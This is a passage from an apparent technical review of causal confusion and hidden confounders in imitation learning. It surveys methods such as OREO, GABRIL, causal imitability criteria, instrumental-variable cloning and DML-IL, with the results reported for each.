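Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, ran tests on a much larger set of Atari games, with and without the previous action printed on the screen. Their method, OREO, tries to stop a policy from relying on any single object. It first trains a network that divides an image into small regions and gives each region one of 512 codes, so that regions showing similar things tend to share a code. While the policy trains, OREO picks codes at random and hides every region with those codes. This would often hide the printed action from a policy that relied on it alone. The method needs no practice in the game and no expert to query.

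They trained a policy to imitate recordings of a game-playing program in each of 27 games, showing it one frame at a time. In the scores below, random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. "Dropout" hides individual units of the network's internal features, without regard to objects. The 2019 method is used without its search, so it learns from recordings alone, like the others.

| Method | Median, no symbol | Median, symbol | Mean, no symbol | Mean, symbol |
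|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 46.7 | 44.1 | 82.0 | 73.2 |
| Dropout | 53.3 | 47.4 | 91.5 | 79.0 |
| 2019 method, no search | 36.8 | 36.2 | 85.4 | 71.7 |
| OREO | 53.6 | 51.2 | 114.9 | 105.6 |

The symbol harmed plain cloning less than the 2019 scores suggest. It lowered the score in 18 games and raised it in eight. Of the three games in the 2019 paper, the score fell from 3.7 to 3.2 in Pong and rose slightly in Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrations were different, so this is not an exact replication, but the results suggest that the large drops reported in 2019 depended on details of the setup.

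OREO raised the mean by about 32 points with the symbol and 33 without it, so ignoring the symbol cannot account for most of the gain. Park and colleagues think the unaltered games also contain nuisance variables, such as the score display in Pong. To check this, they trained one policy on the normal Pong screen and another with the score covered. The first played poorly on both screens, while the second coped with both. This is good evidence for their explanation in Pong, but in the other games a method that only reduces overfitting could produce the same pattern of scores.

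They also tried OREO on driving in CARLA, with 150 demonstrations. On routes with one turn, the success rate rose from 43 percent with plain cloning to 70 percent with OREO. On longer routes with moving obstacles, it rose from 18 to 30 percent. Ordinary dropout reached 59 and 26 percent, so hiding whole objects accounts for only part of the improvement.

### Using the expert's gaze

People tend to look at what matters for their next action, so their eye movements could show a learner which parts of an image to use. For *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games in front of an eye tracker. They mapped where the player was looking in each frame, using the gaze points from shortly before and after it. During training, a second penalty pushes the policy's image network to be most active in those places, and the trained policy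 works without an eye tracker.

In these experiments, plain cloning scored lower with the symbol in all 15 games, by about 30 percent on average. The results may differ from Park and colleagues' because the demonstrators differed. People may hold a button down longer than a game-playing program does, which would make their previous action a better predictor of the next one, but neither group tested this.

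With the symbol on screen, GABRIL improved on plain cloning by an average of 27.1 percent, compared with 11.3 percent for OREO. Without the symbol, GABRIL and OREO both improved on plain cloning by 13.0 percent. GABRIL's advantage over OREO therefore appeared only when there was a known distraction, as one would expect if gaze steers the policy away from it. Still, covering the symbol would have worked better than tracking the player's gaze in 11 of the 15 games, where plain cloning without the symbol outscored GABRIL with it.

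Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested driving on the 10 Bench2Drive tasks they thought most likely to cause confusion. GABRIL's driving score was 8.2 percent higher than plain cloning's on routes from the demonstrations and 8.5 percent higher on new routes. The researchers note that GABRIL was not designed for the copycat problem. A gaze map shows which part of an image matters, but it cannot keep a policy from relying on evidence of its own past actions in a series of images.

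### What became of the search over masks

Later researchers have adopted the name "causal confusion" and the printed action more widely than the 2019 remedy. The name is also used for reward models, which learn from people's preferences what behavior to reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of causal confusion in these models. Park and colleagues used the 2019 method only for comparison, and had to rebuild it because the public code covered only MountainCar. When they trained a policy on the compressed images, it predicted the expert's actions no better than chance until they changed how the compression network was trained. In six games they also let the method search for the best mask over 100 episodes. Its scores rose slightly but mostly stayed below OREO's.

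Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, kept the compressed image and the mask but replaced the search. Their method requires the designer to be able to pick each demonstration's starting state at random, so that nothing has yet happened to link the brake light to the pedestrian. For each number in the compressed first frame, the method looks for a part of the starting state that is statistically related both to that number and to the expert's next few actions. If there is none, it hides the number from the policy. They prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, this will not hide an input that the expert uses.

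The method needs neither rewards nor expert queries. They tested it on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, each with a marker showing the previous action. It did much better than plain cloning in both tasks. It came close to a policy whose designers had covered the marker by hand on the pole task, but a gap remained on the arm task. They attributed this gap to imperfect disentanglement of the compressed image.

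Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, use the 2019 search, including its regression on episode rewards, but dispute that the inputs have to be disentangled. They prove that the expert's rule for choosing actions from their true causes remains well defined even when the inputs influence one another. This resolves only part of the difficulty, because if a single number blends the pedestrian with the brake light, no mask can keep one and drop the other. De Haan and colleagues tested this kind of blending by rotating the inputs, which lowered rewards.

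Chen and colleagues applied the search to a simulated two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one hand to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table during training, and the researchers removed them for the test. The success rate of the standard policy fell from 89 to 23 percent, while that of the policy with the searched mask fell from 96 to 82 percent. A mask chosen at random reached 48 percent, so a good part of the gain came from training with masks rather than from finding the right one. Training on scenes with varying numbers of extra cubes reached 91 percent but required more varied demonstrations.

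This experiment also probably does not test causal confusion in the 2019 sense. The extra cubes had the same colors and positions in every demonstration, so unlike the brake light, they could not help predict the expert's next action. The robot may have failed simply because the table looked different.

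## Imitation when the expert knows something the learner does not

Spencer and colleagues granted that a hidden common cause would spoil cloning even with unlimited data. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, had already worked out when this happens. They studied learners that lack some of the expert's inputs, and noted in a footnote that the 2019 paper differs by assuming the learner has them all. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) also separates the two problems, citing de Haan and colleagues for the harm that extra information can do and Zhang and colleagues for mismatched inputs.

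### The missing tail light

Drones flying over a highway can record the speeds and positions of cars but not their tail lights, which drivers use when deciding whether to slow down. Zhang and colleagues reduce this to a toy model in which every variable is 0 or 1. V summarizes the speeds and positions, L is the tail light of the car in front, and A is the driver's action. V and L are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The right action is 1 when V and L are equal and 0 when they differ, and it earns a reward of 1. The driver sees both variables and always earns 1. In the drone's recordings, the driver picks each action half the time whatever V is, so a learner that perfectly matches the recorded behavior chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average.

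No policy that sees only V can do better, so a larger network or more recordings would not help. The loss also occurs at a single decision, before the learner's actions can change what it sees. This failure differs from the one in the brake light example, where the learner had all the information it needed.

Zhang and colleagues call a task imitable if the recordings and the causal graph determine a policy π that matches the expert's distribution of rewards, P(y | do(π)) = P(y), in every world that fits the graph. The recordings do not include the reward Y. Their theorem for shared inputs shows that ordinary cloning works if the learner observes pa(A), all the direct causes of the action in the graph, and no unrecorded factor also influences the action. The policy is then π(a | pa(A)) = P(a | pa(A)).

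When the inputs differ, the learner needs a set W of inputs that passes a test called the π-backdoor criterion:

(Y ⊥ A | W) in the graph without the arrows leaving A

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once the arrows leaving A are gone, the action cannot affect the reward, so any remaining link between them comes from shared causes. W passes if knowing it removes that link. Zhang and colleagues prove that the task is imitable if and only if such a set exists. The policy is then π(a | w) = P(a | w), which is cloning from the chosen inputs. The highway task fails because the tail light influences both the action and the reward, and no recorded variable removes the link this creates. If the light influenced only the driver's action, V would pass.

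Sometimes a set passes only if it leaves out a particular input. In another version of the example, the recordings also show whether a car in the left lane is braking. That car responds to the same tail light and to the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. A clone that watches the left-hand car lets the weather influence its action, but the expert never did. In a simulation based on real drone recordings, the clone that used this input had a reward distribution 0.2937 away from the expert's, compared with 0.0018 for a clone that ignored it. Extra information can therefore hurt an imitator when there is a true hidden confounder, and in this case unlimited data would not fix the problem.

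A task that fails the test may still be imitable, because the test uses only the graph and not the frequencies in the data. If the recordings include an outcome through which the action has its entire effect on the reward, the learner can sometimes find a policy that reproduces the recorded distribution of that outcome. The policy's reward will then match the expert's as well.

### Several decisions in a row

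In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021) extended the test to sequences of actions. One of their examples is a self-driving car without a microphone. Human drivers react to horns, but if the car's cameras show everything that makes other drivers honk, the car can infer when a horn would sound. Without the side camera, the car's reward in their toy model drops from 1 to 0.5.

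In a sequence of actions, a learner may have to guess at an early one because it lacks information, and its later actions may or may not make up for the guess. Kumor and colleagues therefore check the actions from last to first. For each action Aᵢ, they redraw the graph so that the learner makes all the later decisions from its own inputs. Aᵢ passes if some set Wᵢ of the inputs available then meets the single-action test in the redrawn graph, or if Aᵢ no longer affects the reward at all. They prove that the expert's performance is imitable exactly when every action passes, and they give an algorithm that finds the input sets efficiently.

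The toy models with rewards of 0.5 and 1 are worst cases. Kumor and colleagues also sampled 10,000 random models for each of four small graphs. On average, cloning from all available inputs missed the expert's average reward by at most 0.26 percent, while their method, where it applied, missed by about 0.04 percent. The theorems establish what a learner can guarantee, but a typical mismatch may affect the reward much less than the worst cases do.

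### Who supplies the causal graph

Applying either test requires knowing the causal graph, including where the hidden causes act. Kumor and colleagues call this "a fundamental requirement". De Haan and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the learner shared the expert's inputs but had to discover the graph.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, acknowledge that the causal graph may not be available. They use partial identification, which finds the range of possibilities consistent with the recordings when they are not enough to identify a single one. From this they derive two variants of GAIL that are guaranteed to reach expert performance in the setting they study. More detailed causal knowledge can make imitability harder to determine. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence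 Relations*, consider independences that hold only in some circumstances and prove that deciding whether a task is imitable is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles every case quickly.

The Columbia group has also combined its criterion with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert is pursuing and trains a policy to maximize it. In a simulated example in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), causal cloning matched the expert and the inverse method did better. The inverse method could do so because it received additional information about the form of the reward.

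Tagor and colleagues tested these methods on long tasks. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze in the wind. The learner cannot observe which way the robot is facing, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, an eastward gust might both push the needle east and lead the expert to turn right. A learner that uses the compass can learn a rule such as "turn right when the needle points east", which sends it into walls when the wind changes. Methods that used every input almost never reached the goal.

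Leaving out the compass was not enough on longer tasks, because choosing the right inputs does not prevent ordinary distribution shift. Causal cloning achieved 88.9 percent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71.2 percent in a large one and 30.8 percent with a humanoid robot, because small errors took the learner into situations missing from the demonstrations. On the same three tasks, the causal version of GAIL achieved 84.6, 13.1 and 0 percent.

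Tagor and colleagues' own methods give the learner a reward signal based on the demonstrations and let it practice. They also check a short window of recent steps instead of the whole episode. These methods averaged about 90 percent of the expert's success rate across all tasks. The researchers had built the hidden causes into the simulations and knew the causal graph, so the experiments show how much knowing the graph helps, but not how a designer would find it.

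### Noise that lasts from one action to the next

A hidden cause can also disturb the demonstrations without the expert seeing it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, consider a pilot flying a drone in wind that lasts from one moment to the next. Choudhury and Bagnell had worked with Spencer on the objection to the 2019 paper, but here there is a true confounder:

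aₜ = π_E(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

The recorded action aₜ is the action the expert intended in state sₜ, plus a new gust uₜ and the previous gust uₜ₋₁. But uₜ₋₁ was also part of the previous action, which moved the drone to sₜ. The previous gust therefore affects both the state the clone receives as input and the action it learns to predict.

A small made-up case shows the size of the bias. Let s be the drone's signed distance from a straight line, and suppose the pilot always steers back by the full distance, so π_E(s) = −s. The drone moves by the recorded action, so sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁, which equals uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂. If gusts are independent and equally strong, on average half of any displacement comes from uₜ₋₁, and that gust also pushes the drone the same way in aₜ. The average recorded action at sₜ is therefore −sₜ + ½sₜ, or −½sₜ. A clone learns to correct only half the error, however many flights it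 trains on. In the same wind, its average squared distance from the line would be twice the pilot's.

The remedy comes from economics. An instrument is a variable that helps predict the input but is unrelated to the hidden noise, and affects the output only through the input. The previous state sₜ₋₁ qualifies, since it contains only older gusts. In the example, a drone that was one meter off the line at the previous step is now half a meter off on average, and the average recorded action is half a meter back toward the line. Dividing −½ by ½ gives −1, which is the pilot's true rule. In general, the learner looks for a policy that satisfies

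E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0

so that its errors average out to zero for every previous state.

Swamy and colleagues offer two algorithms. DoubIL, which needs a simulator, first clones the expert in the usual way, then uses this biased clone to simulate a new current state from each recorded previous state. A second policy learns to predict the recorded action from the simulated state, which does not contain the gust that affected the recorded action. ResiduIL needs only recordings. An adversary is given the previous state and learns to predict the difference between the recorded action and the policy's, while the policy learns to make that difference unpredictable.

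The researchers tested both algorithms by adding noise of this kind to demonstrations from LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and from two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. On LunarLander, both algorithms came closer than cloning to what the expert intended, especially with few demonstrations. On the two robots, they beat cloning on every measure and nearly matched the expert once they had enough data. The noise followed the assumed equation exactly, which is the most favorable case. If noise lasts longer, the learner must use an older state as its instrument, and older states predict the current one less well. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) studies noise that lasts over three actions.

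The method also provides a check that the copycat research lacked. If cloning and an instrument-based method still disagree after training on plenty of data, the recordings probably contain lasting noise, and the noise has the largest effect in the states where the two disagree most.

### Mistaking one's own actions for the expert's

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, a later 2022 paper by the same four researchers (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues), studies a context that only the expert knows and that stays fixed throughout an episode, such as the speed at which a robot is supposed to run. Unlike the tail light, which changes from moment to moment and leaves no trace in the drone's recordings, a fixed context may gradually become apparent. A learner with a memory could then work it out and act as the expert would. Designers often add past states and actions to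 a policy's inputs for this reason, and then find that the policy just repeats what it did before.

The paper explains the repetition with a game that has five arms, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and pulls it 96 percent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. Each pull produces a positive or negative signal, which is wrong 20 percent of the time. The paper varies both error rates, and these values are one example. The learner doesn't know the correct arm, so it pulls one at random and gets a negative signal.

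Suppose the learner treats its own pull as if the expert had made it. If the pulled arm is correct, the chance that an expert would pull it and get a negative signal is 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.192. If one of the other four arms is correct, the chance is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, or 0.032 for all four together. The learner concludes that the pulled arm is correct with probability 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.032), or 0.86. But the learner chose the arm without knowing the context, so the choice is an intervention and is not evidence about which arm is correct. Using only the signal, the probability should be 0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.8), or 0.06.

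| Evidence so far | Belief in the pulled arm, pulls treated as the expert's | Belief in the pulled arm, pulls treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One pull, negative signal | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Two pulls of the same arm, both negative | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A learner that mistakes its own pulls for the expert's grows more confident in an arm even when the arm fails, because it treats each pull as 96 to 1 evidence for that arm over any other and a negative signal as only 4 to 1 evidence against it. Cloning encourages this mistake because every past action in the recordings was the expert's, so it was sensible to learn from those actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, who devised the game in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), called the mistake self-delusion.

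On-policy methods avoid this problem because they train on histories that the learner's own actions produced. In DAgger, the expert labels those histories, and the learner finds from the labels that the signals, unlike its own earlier pulls, carry information about the correct arm. GAIL does not query the expert, but its discriminator can detect that the learner keeps pulling the wrong arm.

In simulations of 2,000 pulls, the on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information. The offline learner matched it for some error rates and failed for others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, it kept pulling the arm it had tried first and was right in only a fifth of episodes. It did better when the expert made more mistakes, because a pull is then weaker evidence about the correct arm.

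Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern in robot control. In the HalfCheetah task, the learner had to run at a target speed it couldn't see, although it could tell whether it was going too fast or too slowly. In the Ant task, the learner was given the target speed only after 200 steps. Adding the last few states and actions to the learner's input made cloning worse in both tasks, while DAgger showed no such sharp decline and eventually predicted the expert's actions better with this history than without it. DAgger also received at least 180 extra runs labeled by the expert, so its overall lead over cloning may partly reflect more data, but that cannot explain why history made cloning worse.

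Swamy and colleagues conclude that preventing latching requires interaction with the environment, and they doubt that the offline copycat remedies have strong guarantees or will necessarily carry over from simulation to the real world. One of those remedies, predicting changes of action, outscored DAgger in simulated traffic, which partly answers these doubts. That result is compatible with the proof, which constructs a problem where one mistake ruins the rest of the episode. The proof rules out a general guarantee for offline methods, but they can still work on particular tasks, as the offline learner did in part of the five-armed game.

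### Separating what the expert sees from what nobody sees

The remedies for noise and for hidden context use the past differently. Against lasting noise, the learner uses an older state to filter out the disturbance. To infer a hidden context, it needs the history as an input, but a recent history also contains traces of the noise. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, combine the two problems in one equation:

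aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) + uₜᵋ

The expert sees uₜᵒ and responds to it, while uₜᵋ is noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. In airline pricing, for example, uₜᵒ is seasonal demand, which the experts know about but the data leave out, and uₜᵋ is noise from changing operating costs, which affects the final prices without the experts knowing.

Their algorithm, DML-IL, assumes that the noise dies out within k steps. It trains a model to generate the last k steps from the history before them, then trains the policy to predict generated actions from generated histories. The older history serves as the instrument and also contains clues about what the expert saw. With J now standing for expected total reward, they prove that

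J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ T²(cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the remaining training error, ν grows as the instrument gets weaker, and c depends on the distribution of the noise. The term δ is an upper bound on how much of the expert's private information cannot be inferred from the history, so even a perfectly trained policy can do worse than the expert if too much is missing.

In the pricing simulation, cloning did little better than random with or without the history. ResiduIL did better because it removes the noise, and DML-IL did best. But once the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL was barely ahead of ResiduIL, because a history that old is little help in predicting current demand. DML-IL also did best on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. It requires noise that adds to the action and a known upper limit on k, which a designer generally cannot verify from the data. Shao and colleagues warn that the method will not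 suit some fields, healthcare in particular.

They also fit the 2019 paper into their framework by treating the hazard that made the driver brake as the hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light. But they add that de Haan and colleagues were solving a different practical problem, because in the 2019 examples the learner can observe that cause or infer it from its inputs.
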